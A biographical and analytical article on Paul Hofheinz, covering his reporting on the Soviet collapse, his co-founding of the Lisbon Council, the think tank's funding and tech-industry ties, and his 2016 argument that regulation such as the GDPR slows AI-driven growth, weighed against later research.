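# Paul Hofheinz: journalist, co-founder of the Lisbon Council and commentator on European AI policy

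## From foreign correspondent to think-tank founder, 1985–2003

Paul Hofheinz was an American journalist who became a think-tank director in Brussels. In 2003 he co-founded the Lisbon Council, which works on economic growth and competitiveness in Europe, and he was its president when he died in April 2025. His two main texts on artificial intelligence date from 2016 and 2018, several years before the European Union adopted its AI Act, the 2024 law that sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is. He came to the subject from reporting on politics and economics, and he wrote for the people who draft and vote on European law. His work is of interest mainly because it shows how someone who badly wanted Europe to grow faster thought about AI while the EU was still deciding how to regulate it.

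Hofheinz took a degree in history at Yale, where he won two prizes on graduating, and a master's in Russian politics at the London School of Economics. He had lived and worked in Europe since 1985, according to European Forum Alpbach's *Paul Hofheinz*, a short CV on the Austrian conference's website. He began his career as a reporter in Time magazine's London office, according to ITIF's *Paul Hofheinz*, a fuller biography from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. He then moved to the business magazine Fortune as associate editor, with spells as bureau chief in Bonn and Moscow. The Moscow posting lasted two years, but neither biography gives the dates. He spoke Russian and French.

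### Fortune and the Soviet collapse

Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the Soviet Union since 1985, had loosened state control of public debate (glasnost) and, more hesitantly, of the economy (perestroika). In August 1991 a group of hard-line officials detained him and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, the largest of the 15 Soviet republics, led the resistance from the parliament building. The coup collapsed within three days, and the Soviet Union broke up by the end of the year.

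Hofheinz covered the collapse for Fortune in a three-part series that won the 1992 Olive Branch Award from a New York University centre that studied war, peace and the media. ITIF records the prize but does not name the articles. The series may have included *Let's Do Business*, a long piece published on 23 September 1991, a month after the coup. In it, Hofheinz (1991) told American companies that the country was more open to them than ever before and that those who waited for order would lose out to those who did not. Nine colleagues contributed reporting.

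He acknowledged the poor state of the economy. Output had fallen by 10 percent in the first half of the year, and the budget deficit stood at $33.5 billion. The government was printing money to pay its bills, which had pushed inflation to 250 percent. By some estimates Moscow was more than $60 billion behind on its payments to foreign creditors. He was still hopeful because he saw the coup as partly a fight over who would run the economy.

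The argument was that Soviet law gave nobody real property rights, so Communist Party officials had in effect owned the country and run it by issuing orders. Six years of reform had begun to make them unnecessary, and they struck back while they still could. Government statistics put 16 percent of the 135 million Soviet workers, more than 21 million people, in cooperatives or other private businesses. On the second day of the coup the KGB, the security police, opened 157 investigations into "economic crimes", and by its own count at least two-thirds involved foreign firms in joint ventures. The director of a newly privatised electronics factory told Fortune that the bureaucrats "were scared that no one would need them at all".

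Hofheinz also found people from the new private sector on the barricades. One of the three people who died there, Vladimir Usov, negotiated contracts for a joint venture that explored for oil abroad. Young employees of Pizza Hut carried 300 pizzas and 20 cases of Pepsi to the demonstrators and got 60 of the pizzas into the besieged parliament. The KGB figures are good evidence that the plotters meant to target private business, but the pizza delivery explains little about why tens of thousands of other people stood in front of tanks. Hofheinz was careful to credit the crowd with a taste for freedom and democracy first, and claimed only that economic reform had "also helped" to bring it out.

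Much then depended on Grigori Yavlinsky, a 39-year-old economist on the four-man committee that Gorbachev had just appointed to remake economic policy. Yavlinsky had spent a month at Harvard that year working out a timetable for moving to a market economy. It resembled the "shock therapy" that Poland had begun the year before, but spread over a longer period. Yavlinsky was keeping quiet about his next steps, but Western diplomats expected him to cut state spending, legalise private property and free prices, so that the rouble would regain some value and people could exchange it for dollars. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would receive large-scale American and European aid in return and, in time, join the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

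Ten of the 15 republics had declared independence by the time Fortune went to press. In the boldest part of the article, Hofheinz argued that the break-up of the union could turn out to be "a big plus" for investors. For 15 months the republics and Moscow had been passing contradictory laws, and foreign firms could not tell which to obey. The break-up would end that conflict and leave power with the republics, which had always been friendlier to markets. The republics were also poor, so Georgia and Moldavia, for example, would offer generous terms to get the roads and telephones they needed. He expected the republics to keep trading with each other, whatever their politicians said in public, because most depended on their neighbours (the Baltic states ran their industries on Soviet oil).

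The coup's failure seemed to help Chevron, but its effect on Amoco was unclear. Chevron had been negotiating on and off for four years over the Tengiz field in Kazakhstan, which held an estimated 25 billion barrels, while officials in Moscow attacked the company in the press and lobbied Gorbachev to stop the talks. The failed coup left those officials in disarray, and Chevron hoped to close the deal quickly with the Kazakhs. Amoco had won the right to develop fields in the Caspian Sea off Azerbaijan, but one of its partners was the oil ministry in Moscow. Its negotiator thought it too early to tell whether the coup attempt would affect the venture, and added that a main concern for any business dealing with the Soviets was to clarify who was responsible for what. Hofheinz also reported that the optimism would be justified only if there was a clear commercial law, each republic had working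 banks, and the republics did not turn on each other.

Some of this held up well. Chevron signed for Tengiz in 1993, and the field became one of the largest foreign investments in the former Soviet Union. But the broader picture was much worse than the article led its readers to expect. No government carried out Yavlinsky's plan. Russia freed most prices in January 1992 under a different set of reformers, inflation that year reached about 2,500 percent, and the economy shrank for most of the decade. *Rest in peace, Paul*, a tribute from Public Digital, a consultancy that worked with Hofheinz in his later years, credits him with predicting Russia's economic and political troubles after the Gorbachev reforms. *Let's Do Business* supports that only in part. It covers the dangers, several of them with figures, but it emphasizes the opportunity, and most of the people it quotes are American executives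 and Soviet entrepreneurs who had reason to hope for the best.

### Brussels and the rules for finance

In 1998 and 1999 Hofheinz was managing editor of Central European Economic Review, a publication of The Wall Street Journal Europe. During those years Russia defaulted on its domestic debt, and several of its former satellites opened talks on joining the EU. From 2000 to 2003 he reported for the Journal from Brussels on economic affairs and the regulation of financial markets. According to ITIF, he also covered European integration, emerging markets and Russian politics for the paper. European Forum Alpbach adds that he commented on eastern Europe and corporate governance for the television channel CNBC.

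The Brussels job put him close to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which has the near-exclusive right to propose EU laws. Its officials draft them, usually after long consultation with governments, companies and campaigners. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then amend the draft and must both agree before most laws can pass. The Commission also checks that national governments apply the laws, and can sue those that do not.

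The big project on his beat was the Financial Services Action Plan, a programme of some forty measures that the Commission had launched in 1999 and meant to complete by 2005. It aimed to merge national markets into a single one. For example, a company would be able to raise money across the EU with one prospectus, and all listed firms would draw up their accounts to the same standards. Michael Oxley, chairman of the House Financial Services Committee in Washington, said at a hearing on the plan that it was a "total overhaul" of Europe's financial sector with major implications for the American industry.

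Progress was slow where national interests conflicted. In July 2001 the European Parliament rejected a proposed law on company takeovers, twelve years in the making, on a tied vote of 273 to 273, largely because German members feared it would expose their country's firms to hostile bids. Such disputes gave reporters covering financial regulation plenty to write about, and Public Digital says Hofheinz's work for the Journal shed light on "the internal frictions within the European project".

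### The Lisbon Strategy and the think tank that took its name

While Hofheinz was reporting from Brussels, the EU was trying to carry out the Lisbon Strategy. The leaders of its 15 member states had met in Lisbon in March 2000 and set the goal of making the EU "the most competitive and dynamic knowledge-based economy in the world" by 2010. They were looking at the United States, where productivity growth had sped up in the second half of the 1990s as companies took up computers and the internet, while in Europe it had slowed. The strategy assumed economic growth of about 3 percent a year and aimed to raise the share of working-age people in jobs from 61 percent to as close to 70 percent as possible. At a summit in Barcelona two years later, the leaders added a target of spending 3 percent of GDP on research and development by 2010.

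The weak point was the means of reaching these goals, because national governments were responsible for labour markets, pensions, schools and most research budgets, and the leaders did not want to give up that control. They agreed instead to set common targets, compare results every year and learn from whoever was doing best. A government that fell behind faced some embarrassment but no penalty.

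By 2003 the plan looked to be in trouble. The technology boom that had inspired it had ended within weeks of the Lisbon summit. EU growth had dropped from above 3 percent in 2000 to around 1 percent in 2002 and 2003, research spending was stuck at just under 2 percent of GDP, and the employment rate had risen by only a few points. In July 2003 a group of economists under André Sapir, whom the Commission's president had asked to review the EU's economic system, reported that growth had been disappointing and proposed moving money in the EU budget from farming to research and other investment. It was a little early to call the strategy a failure, with seven of its ten years left and the world economy in a slump. But the plan needed 3 percent growth, actual growth was about a third of that, and nobody had the power to make governments keep their commitments. In late 2004 an official review under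 the former Dutch prime minister Wim Kok blamed an overloaded agenda and a lack of political will.

The Lisbon Council dates from 2003, amid this disappointment, and took its name from the strategy. The name causes some confusion, because two EU institutions also have "Council" in their titles and the summit of March 2000 was officially the Lisbon European Council. Hofheinz's organisation is a private think tank with no official standing. ITIF describes it as independent and non-partisan.

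Most accounts name Hofheinz and Ann Mettler as the founders of the Lisbon Council, but the organisation also counts Tjark de Lange, an entrepreneur and its treasurer. *New Leadership, Same Values* (2025), a statement the Lisbon Council issued after Hofheinz's death, lists him as a co-founder. The statement also announced de Lange's appointment as president, so the organisation had some reason to stress his long service. But Mettler's word ought to settle the matter, and in the statement she calls him a "fellow co-founder" and says that he was part of the work from the earliest days.

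The clearest explanation of why Hofheinz gave up reporting to found the Lisbon Council comes from the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that had worked with him for 15 years. In *PPI Statement on Passing of Paul Hofheinz* (Marshall and Lewis, 2025), its president, Will Marshall, attributed the founding to an American's passion for European unity and prosperity and for closer transatlantic ties. Marshall was a friend writing in mourning, more than twenty years after the event, but his account fits the choice of name, since anyone who named an organisation after the Lisbon Strategy in 2003 presumably still wanted the strategy to work.

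A Brussels think tank tries to influence laws that it can neither draft nor vote on. It publishes studies with recommendations, brings officials, politicians and company heads together, and tries to present its ideas to the Commission early, because a proposal is easiest to change before it is published. Hofheinz did this partly as a reporter would. Public Digital's tribute to him recalls that he took the Commission "at its word" about the knowledge-based economy and pressed politicians and officials on whether they were delivering it. The tribute also contains the only direct link between his earlier career and his later way of arguing. His colleagues found that he knew Russian, European and American history so well that a conversation with him became a lesson in realpolitik and a warning against isolationism.

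## Running the Lisbon Council and turning to digital policy, 2003–2025

In November 2016 the Lisbon Council held a working lunch on artificial intelligence. Greg Corrado, a senior scientist in Google's AI research programme, opened with an overview of what the technology might soon make possible and the problems it could cause. Hofheinz presented a short discussion paper, the first of his two main texts on AI. According to the Lisbon Council's newsletter, three senior European Commission officials led the open discussion that filled the rest of the 90 minutes.

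Vladimír Šucha was director-general of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The other two worked in cabinets, the small teams of political advisers who serve each commissioner and negotiate draft laws with one another before the Commission publishes them. António Vicente headed the cabinet of Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, and Thibaut Kleiner was deputy head of the cabinet of Günther Oettinger, the commissioner for the digital economy. The Commission did not propose the AI Act until April 2021, so in 2016 Hofheinz could only hope to influence how these people thought about AI before anyone asked them to write rules for it.

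The Lisbon Council kept to this format. Its newsletter for the first half of 2025 reported a roundtable on AI safety for which Nvidia's head of AI and legal ethics flew in from California (Lisbon Council, 2025). It also reported a discussion of online search between Google's head of search and Dragoș Tudorache, who had co-led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act and had since joined a Commission cabinet. Companies were not always the only speakers. At a lunch on digital advertising that spring, a Google vice-president shared the programme with the Commission's head of consumer law and the head of digital policy at BEUC, the European consumer organisation. The 2016 newsletter lists no such critic at the AI lunch.

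Hofheinz wrote for the organisation and ran it from day to day. He supervised other people's research, hosted events and, in 2011, advised the Polish government on its first turn in the EU's rotating presidency, according to ITIF. He had good access to the Commission. LobbyFacts' *The Lisbon Council for Economic Competitiveness and Social Renewal asbl*, a page on a campaigners' website that republishes the EU's register of lobbyists, lists 20 meetings with commissioners, their advisers or heads of department between December 2014 and August 2023. The earliest was with Moedas himself, in his second month in office. Seven were with the team of Andrus Ansip, the vice-president in charge of removing national barriers to online trade. Some of the others were large gatherings, such as a dinner in August 2023 with 13 other think tanks. The list omits the AI lunch, although all three officials held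 posts it covers, so the real number of contacts was probably higher.

### From competitiveness rankings to start-ups

For years the Lisbon Council's best-known product was the Euro Plus Monitor, a ranking of European economies that had little to do with technology. The council published it with the German bank Berenberg from 2011. It ranked countries separately by how healthy their economies were and how quickly they were fixing their problems. Greece could come near the bottom for health and near the top for adjustment, because it was cutting its deficits and labour costs faster than any other country. The 2016 edition, which covered all 28 EU members, reported that eurozone growth was close to its trend rate of 1.5 percent and that unemployment was falling. It treated populism as the main danger to the recovery.

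A trend growth rate of 1.5 percent was half of what the Lisbon Strategy had assumed. Faster growth in Europe required new sources of productivity, and in the mid-2010s digital technology was the obvious candidate. By mid-2016 most of Hofheinz's work concerned the digital economy, though he kept his other interests. In July of that year he published an article arguing that Europe could improve its energy efficiency by 70 percent with existing technology.

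In February 2015 he and Robert Atkinson, the president of ITIF, published *China's Dangerous Digital Agenda* on the commentary site Project Syndicate. They argued that China's online giants posed a bigger threat to Europe than America's. This went against the mood in Brussels. Three months earlier the European Parliament had passed a symbolic resolution in favor of breaking up Google, and the Commission was four years into a competition case against the company.

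There was a reasonable case for their view. Beijing blocked Google and Facebook, which let Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu grow very large in a protected home market, and Alibaba had just raised $25 billion in New York, then the biggest share offering in history. European companies could compete with Google in California if they were good enough, but they had no comparable chance in China. But Europeans barely used the Chinese services, while Google handled more than nine in ten of their searches, so possible future competition from China was a poor reason to go easy on Google's monopoly.

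Events since then have mostly supported the other side's view of market power. When the Commission named the first "gatekeepers" under its new law on dominant platforms in September 2023, five of the six were American. The sixth was TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, which almost nobody in Europe had heard of in 2015. Hofheinz and Atkinson were right that Chinese internet companies would arrive in force, and European retailers now complain loudly about the shopping apps Temu and Shein. But their prediction was several years early, and the American companies did not become less of a problem in the meantime.

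His next big subject was why Europe produced so few large technology companies. In *From Startup to Scale Up* (2016), he and Sergey Filippov, a colleague at the Lisbon Council, looked at what happens to a young company after it has proved that its idea works. The Lisbon Council started from the view that Europe had plenty of good ideas but was bad at helping them grow, and it blamed a broken "funding escalator". A start-up usually lives first on its founders' savings, then on money from wealthy individuals, then on increasingly large rounds of venture capital, until it sells shares to the public or finds a buyer. If funding is missing at one stage, the company can't reach the next. European founders could often raise the first million or two, but European venture funds were too small to supply the tens of millions needed later, so the best companies sold out early or moved to the United States.

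One remedy was a fund of funds, which invests in venture capital funds instead of directly in companies. A large public fund of funds makes it easier for fund managers to attract pension funds and insurers, and the resulting larger venture funds can invest more in each company. Moedas took up the idea in a lecture at the 2016 European Digital Forum. He announced "two major initiatives to mobilise investment in disruptive innovation" and said they responded directly to recommendations in the report by Hofheinz and Filippov.

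That is unusually explicit credit for a think tank, but it should be partly discounted because Moedas was a guest at the authors' own event. The Forum was a joint project of the Lisbon Council, the British innovation foundation Nesta, the research firm Open Evidence and Startup Europe, a Commission initiative, so the Commission was partly responding to recommendations from a body it helped to run. The Commission had also promised a European fund of funds in September 2015, in its plan for a single capital market. The report most likely helped advance an existing idea.

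In April 2018 the Commission and the European Investment Fund launched the fund of funds as VentureEU, with up to €410 million of EU money spread over six private fund managers, who aimed to raise €2.1 billion in total. (The Lisbon Council's account of the lecture does not name the second initiative, so its fate is hard to trace.) VentureEU did not close the gap in late-stage funding, and in 2023 the European Investment Bank and five governments set up another fund of funds, worth €3.75 billion, for companies at that stage.

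The Lisbon Council also tried crowdsourcing. Oettinger had asked the Forum, on stage at the CeBIT technology fair in Hanover, what he needed to do to help start-ups grow. Its staff collected suggestions from several dozen entrepreneurs and start-up associations and turned them into a manifesto with 49 recommendations, which more than 200 founders and association heads had signed by the end of 2016. The Commission promised to act on the manifesto, though such a long list lets officials choose the convenient recommendations.

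### Money and independence

The AI lunch was part of Industries of the Future, a programme the Lisbon Council ran with Google and FTI Consulting, an American firm whose services include advising companies on dealing with regulators. Google therefore helped run the series in which one of its own scientists briefed the officials who would one day regulate its products. The Lisbon Council disclosed the partnership in its newsletter. In the 2018 brief on AI ethics, Hofheinz also thanked Google staff for access to their laboratory in Zurich.

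Google had a more immediate interest in other parts of the programme. The Lisbon Council prepared a paper on the economics of news for a roundtable with publishers in autumn 2016. The paper concluded that the news business does best when it embraces innovation and looks for new business models. In September the Commission had proposed giving publishers a new right to charge online services for using their articles, which Google opposed. That autumn the Lisbon Council also hosted Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, who warned that heavy regulation of open-source or modular software platforms could harm consumers. The Commission had charged Google in April over its contracts with makers of Android phones. Google's defence was largely that the contracts kept Android from fragmenting into incompatible versions, and fragmentation was the subject of Yoo's paper.

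Companies supplied a fairly small part of the budget, at least in the last years of Hofheinz's presidency. The figures below come from the Lisbon Council's *Financial Report 2024* (2025), which an outside auditor approved.

| Income | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | €1,806,988 | €2,505,755 |
| Donations | €310,305 | €489,383 |
| Research | €192,034 | €179,254 |
| Total | €2,309,327 | €3,174,392 |

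Nearly all the grant money in 2023 came from the EU. The Lisbon Council's entry in the Transparency Register, as reproduced by LobbyFacts, lists €1,722,700 from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, €50,000 from a fund for cross-border infrastructure and €30,000 from a programme for digital technology. These sums add up to within about €4,000 of the grants in the accounts. If the 2024 grants were also public money, companies provided at most about a fifth of that year's income, even if they made all the donations and paid for all the research.

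Donations made up a fifth of the income but may have paid for much more than a fifth of the policy debates. Donors are interested in these debates, and their money is usually easier to spend on them than EU research grants, which are tied to particular projects. In 2025 the Lisbon Council belonged to more than 25 research consortia, including one that tested AI tools for fighting wildfires in Sardinia and another that gathered data on corruption. On its web page *Meet the Secretariat and Fellows*, the Council says EU-backed projects made possible roughly two-thirds of its activities in 2024 and 2025.

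The biggest funder was therefore the Commission, the institution Hofheinz was trying to persuade. This creates a different problem from company money, because a think tank that depends on Commission grants has a reason to soften its criticism of the Commission. However, outside experts normally judge Horizon bids, and they have no reason to care what an applicant thinks of a draft law.

The first published criticism of the Lisbon Council's finances came from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against business lobbying. In spring 2005 it asked 15 think tanks who funded them. The group's report, *Transparency unthinkable?* (2005), said that the Lisbon Council did not answer its emails and promised by telephone to call back but never did. The group also disliked the Lisbon Council's politics, and described its purpose as speeding up "neoliberal economic reforms". By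 the time of the group's second survey, *Brussels think tanks persist in funding secrecy* (2006), the Lisbon Council was thanking 15 companies on its website for supporting it in its "formative years". They included the technology companies Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, as well as ExxonMobil, Shell, Allianz, Morgan Stanley, Tesco and Kapp, the Dutch company that co-founder Tjark de Lange runs.

None of those 15 appears among the supporters that the Lisbon Council thanked for 2023 and 2024. The companies on the later list were Amazon and its cloud business, Apple, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce, Stripe and the technology research firm IDC. The donors thus shifted toward technology, much as Hofheinz's subjects did. The lists don't show whether he chose subjects that would attract funding, technology companies sought out a think tank that already worked on their business, or both.

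Google was a supporter of the Lisbon Council by 2012, when it and an EU agency jointly paid for the think tank's study of intellectual property. One of the authors was Ian Hargreaves, a journalist and academic whose earlier review for the British government had recommended looser copyright rules. He presented the study at a summit chaired by Neelie Kroes, then the commissioner responsible for digital policy. *Google's Academic Influence in Europe*, a report by the American watchdog Campaign for Accountability, cited the study as a case of Google and the Commission together funding arguments that suited the company. The study had acknowledged both funders. The Times covered the watchdog's report in March 2018 under the headline *Google spends tens of millions on think tanks that back its policies* (Bridge, 2018). Oracle, which was fighting Google in court, had confirmed in 2016 that it helped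 pay for the watchdog's research on Google.

In *The Lobby Network*, Bank, Duffy and colleagues (2021) counted the Lisbon Council among 14 think tanks and other policy groups with close ties to large technology companies, in its case Google, Facebook and Apple. They relied on the companies' own declarations, several of which appeared only after campaigners had complained in 2020. They added that such groups do not all represent their funders' interests. As examples of work that seemed to do so, they cited a study by ECIPE, another Brussels think tank, and the output of the Center for Data Innovation, which is part of Atkinson's ITIF. They argued that it is a problem when think tanks depend on an industry and write about the laws that govern it, even if their analysis is balanced.

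In the most recent assessment, *Think tanks in Brussels*, from the French government's planning office, Blum (2026) estimated that Google gives around €1 million a year to some twenty of the larger Brussels institutes, more than any other private donor. He ranked the Lisbon Council 11th of 20 for the diversity of its funding, with eight funders of two types. Bruegel, the economics institute that came first, had 60 funders of five types. The comparison casts some doubt on the Lisbon Council's description of its funding as "diversified". Blum saw no strict causal link between money and research, but thought funding could affect which subjects and angles a whole field of think tanks takes up.

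The Lisbon Council names its supporters but, unlike some other institutes, does not publish how much each company gives. Its standard disclaimer is that support "does not constitute endorsement" of its views. This protects donors from association with the think tank, but the usual concern is that donors influence the think tank. The organisation comes closer to addressing that concern in its Transparency Register entry, where it states that its analysts' views are independent, that independent think-tankers and small-business leaders oversee it, and that it neither represents any interest nor spends money on lobbying.

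None of this is evidence that sponsors told Hofheinz what to think. He was recommending open markets and foreign investment to Fortune readers in 1991, seven years before Google was founded. The company ties probably had more effect on who was invited to events than on his views. Many people in Brussels had opinions about AI in 2016, but few could arrange for their own scientist to have lunch with advisers to two commissioners. Publishing the size of each donation would have made the effect of the ties easier to judge.

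### The last summit and the succession

Hofheinz returned to the problem of growing companies at the Scaling Europe Summit, which the Lisbon Council convened with the payments company Stripe on 8 April 2025. It was his last public event, according to Public Digital, whose founders had been fellows of the Lisbon Council since 2019. At the Solvay Library, next to the European Parliament, he interviewed John Collison, the Irish entrepreneur who founded Stripe with his brother, about the company's growth and the policies that might help others grow in the same way. Some 150 entrepreneurs, policymakers and analysts attended, according to the Lisbon Council's *How Startups and Scaleups Can Grow a Competitive Online Economy* (2025), though the council's newsletter gives the number as 180.

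The summit also launched *When Europe Scales*, a policy brief by Lisbon Council Research. It made recommendations on building a single market that works for expanding companies, attracting and keeping skilled people, and designing regulation for digital business. In its subtitle, the brief described good regulation as "more important than ever", a more favourable line on rules than start-up lobbies usually take. It focused less on the supply of capital than the 2016 report had, and more on the legal and practical obstacles companies meet when they expand across borders.

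One panel discussed EU Inc, a campaign for a single European form of company that founders could use in every member state instead of following 27 sets of national rules. The panel included a manager from Stripe Atlas, Stripe's service for founders setting up companies, along with a senior Commission official, an investor who co-led the campaign and the head of the scooter firm Voi. Stripe had a commercial interest in the subject and practical knowledge of how founders incorporate. András Inotai, who led the Commission's taskforce on start-ups, closed the day with a speech on the strategy his team was preparing. The Commission adopted the strategy seven weeks later.

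Hofheinz died later that month. He had been both president and executive director, and in May the board separated the two jobs. David Osimo, the Lisbon Council's director of research, became executive director, responsible for strategy, research and long-term finances. De Lange, still treasurer, took over as president and head of the board.

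## The 2016 paper: AI, growth and the cost of regulation

Hofheinz's first text on AI, the Lisbon Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, runs to five pages, plus some questions for discussion and a reading list. It carries only the organisation's name, but the Lisbon Council's newsletter credits the argument to Hofheinz, and so does the bibliography of *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, his 2018 brief. He wrote it to start a conversation over lunch, and it has few figures and a lot of advice. The economic argument goes like this:

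1. In a rich economy, productivity growth is the only lasting source of economic growth.
2. AI will raise productivity.
3. So a country that rejects AI, or regulates it in ways that slow it down, will have lower living standards than countries that do not.

Hofheinz took the first step of his argument from the economist Bart van Ark, and most economists would accept it. Incomes in a rich country can keep rising only if people find better ways of producing things, because most willing workers already have jobs and buying more of the same machines brings ever smaller gains. Few people dispute the second step either. Even Bruegel's *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025), a policy brief critical of the Commission's plans to loosen digital rules, accepts that digital technology can raise productivity significantly.

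Hofheinz's conclusion, as he worded it, is almost true by definition, because a rule that slows a useful technology must delay some of its benefits. He gave no estimate of how much European rules were slowing AI. He also seems to have meant income when he wrote of living standards, though people may reasonably accept a slightly lower income in return for more privacy or fewer dangerous products.

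His second point was that AI needs large amounts of data, and that Europe's data rules were uneven and "sometimes overly restrictive". In October 2015 the EU's top court had struck down the Commission's arrangement for sending personal data to the United States and confirmed that national regulators could investigate such transfers themselves. National governments were also adding their own requirements to the GDPR, the EU's new law on personal data. Hofheinz feared that this practice, known in Brussels as gold-plating, would defeat the purpose of having one European law. He suggested that Europe first describe the data economy it wanted, including credible privacy protection, and then decide which rules that economy needed.

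Third, he thought Europe could lead in AI by building it into high-end manufactured goods. American companies were better at software, but European ones had long excelled at combining software with machines and could charge more for the result.

He ended by writing that making the gains from AI available to everyone was perhaps "the regulator's chief responsibility", a bigger role for the state than the rest of the paper suggests. But he mostly proposed restraint, through a supportive legal framework and a willingness to leave the market alone where problems "may not exist". He did not explain why leaving the market alone would bring those gains to the people and regions that were already behind.

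### What the GDPR has cost

In November 2016 the GDPR was already law, but companies had until 25 May 2018 to comply, so Hofheinz was forecasting its effects. The law requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for every use of personal data, to state the purpose in advance and to collect no more than they need. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

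The widely cited *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) strongly supports him. It followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new apps fell by 47.2 percent.

Janßen and colleagues explained the fall in new apps with a simple model. A developer launches an app if its expected revenue exceeds the cost of development, C₀. The GDPR raises that cost to C₁ and, by restricting targeted advertising, cuts revenue by Δ, so expected revenue before the cut must now exceed C₁ + Δ. Developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed, so the higher threshold keeps out apps that would have succeeded as well as ones that would have failed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly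 as much as the number of launches, which fits the model. The researchers estimated that consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, would fall by 32 percent in the long run.

The study has no comparison group, because the GDPR covers any firm that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the firm is based, and so affected apps all over the world at once. Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns of the University of Oxford (2022) suggested that Google's own policies were a more likely cause. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and in 2018 it carried out its first big removal of outdated apps. On one day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR applied, 116,654 apps disappeared from the store. Apple had always removed neglected apps, and its store saw no comparable drop, though the GDPR covered its developers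 too. Europe also brought in less than 18 percent of the Play Store's revenue, so it is hard to believe that one European law drove out a third of the apps.

The study's more convincing evidence is a survey of 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The law probably drove some apps off the market, but far fewer than a third.

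In their February 2026 research review, *Innovation and the GDPR*, Martin and von Grafenstein agreed with the Oxford critics about the apps and with Hofheinz on the larger question. They had expected to find modest effects at most, but concluded that the GDPR was significantly harming innovation in Europe. In *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, Johnson (2024) had also found that most studies reported harm to firms, along with some gains in privacy.

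Most of the measured effects are small, though. Among German firms, sales of products new to the market fell by 0.9 percent, while sales of products new only to the firm rose by 1.8 percent. EU companies' AI patents fell by 1.1 percent after 2018. The effect on venture capital was much larger. The number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 22 to 25 percent compared with the United States and earlier trends, mainly because American investors held back.

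More companies are complaining about the GDPR. Bitkom, the German digital industry's trade association, found in 2024 that 52 percent of firms thought it obstructed their use of AI, up from 34 percent a year earlier. ZEW, an economic research institute, put the share at 24 percent among firms in the information economy, up from 13 percent in 2020. ZEW's lower figure is probably more reliable, because companies have little reason not to complain about regulation and Bitkom lobbies on data law. Most of the firmer estimates stop around 2021, before generative AI became widely used, so the effect on AI since then could be much larger.

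One widely cited estimate of the GDPR's cost is unreliable. In September 2025 Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness guides the Commission, said that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20 percent. The estimate comes from a study of a global cloud provider's customers. By 2020 the European customers were storing 26 percent less data than the American ones, relative to earlier trends. Martin and von Grafenstein rejected the estimate because the biggest drop was among manufacturers, which have less reason to handle personal data than software firms do, and because American investment in AI was growing rapidly in the same years. Bruegel objected that a law requiring firms to collect less data is meant to make data more expensive.

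Hofheinz's complaint about uneven national rules has held up best. In Finland, the GDPR did not harm research using medical registries, but a 2020 national law on the reuse of health data did. Researchers at a large German university hospital wanted to share clinical data but ended up sharing very little, whereas the Dutch and the Austrians seem to apply the GDPR less strictly. In *AI power play*, a Euronews article from January 2026, Batista Cabanas and Heinz reported that AI developers in some member states blamed differing interpretations of the GDPR for limiting the datasets they could use.

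### Capital, markets and research

The GDPR can be costly without being the main reason Europe lags. Bruegel's *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026) gives regulation only a marginal role in that lag. Europe's share of the world's high-tech research spending fell from 22 percent in 2003 to 18 percent in 2013, well before the GDPR applied. Between 2013 and 2024, private investors put $471 billion into AI in the United States, $119 billion in China and around $50 billion in the EU. European industry also paid more than twice as much for electricity in 2024 as Chinese industry.

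Bruegel also cites China, whose best models it estimated to be only two months behind America's despite strict and frequently changing rules. That is good evidence that a heavily regulated industry can still do well. But most of the Chinese rules Bruegel lists concern what chatbots may be trained on, what people may post and whether data may leave the country, so they are a poor test of what European privacy law costs.

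Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, also looked beyond regulation, attributing the transatlantic gap to differences in capital markets, bankruptcy law, immigration policy, labour rules and companies' room to grow. Hofheinz would have agreed with much of this. In 2016 he also co-wrote the report that blamed broken funding for Europe's shortage of large technology companies. In the AI paper, however, he only asked, in a discussion question, whether Europe was spending enough on research.

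The two explanations overlap, because if the GDPR deterred American venture capital, regulation caused part of the funding gap. But it cannot have caused most of it. If the figures are taken at face value, a quarter fewer deals, each a third smaller (the highest estimate in the review), would at most halve the money invested. Doubling the EU's $50 billion to reverse that loss would still leave it with less than a quarter of the American total.

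The research figures also raise a problem for his hopes for manufacturing. CERRE's *Charting a European path to competitiveness* (2026), from a Brussels think tank that studies regulation, attributes Europe's lag partly to private research spending that is low and concentrated in industries such as cars and chemicals. Hofheinz saw Europe's opening in high-end manufacturing of this kind. He wanted such industries to change by adopting AI, so he may yet be right, but they would have to buy much of it abroad. Batista Cabanas and Heinz counted 40 foundation models (the large systems on which other AI products run) from the United States, 15 from China and three from Europe.

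Rules might also help growth by making customers more willing to use a technology. Bruegel cites theoretical work in which privacy rules raise demand enough to encourage innovation, provided enough people care about privacy. There is little evidence for this. Martin and von Grafenstein found only one empirical study of whether the GDPR had increased trust, and it showed no increase.

The case for preventing harm does not depend on growth. In one example from Bruegel, removing gender bias from prediction models in online retail raised costs by 8 to 10 percent. A government could reasonably decide that equal treatment is worth that much. Hofheinz's argument gives governments a reason to count such costs, but no way to judge when they are too high.

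### Superintelligence and the limits of machines

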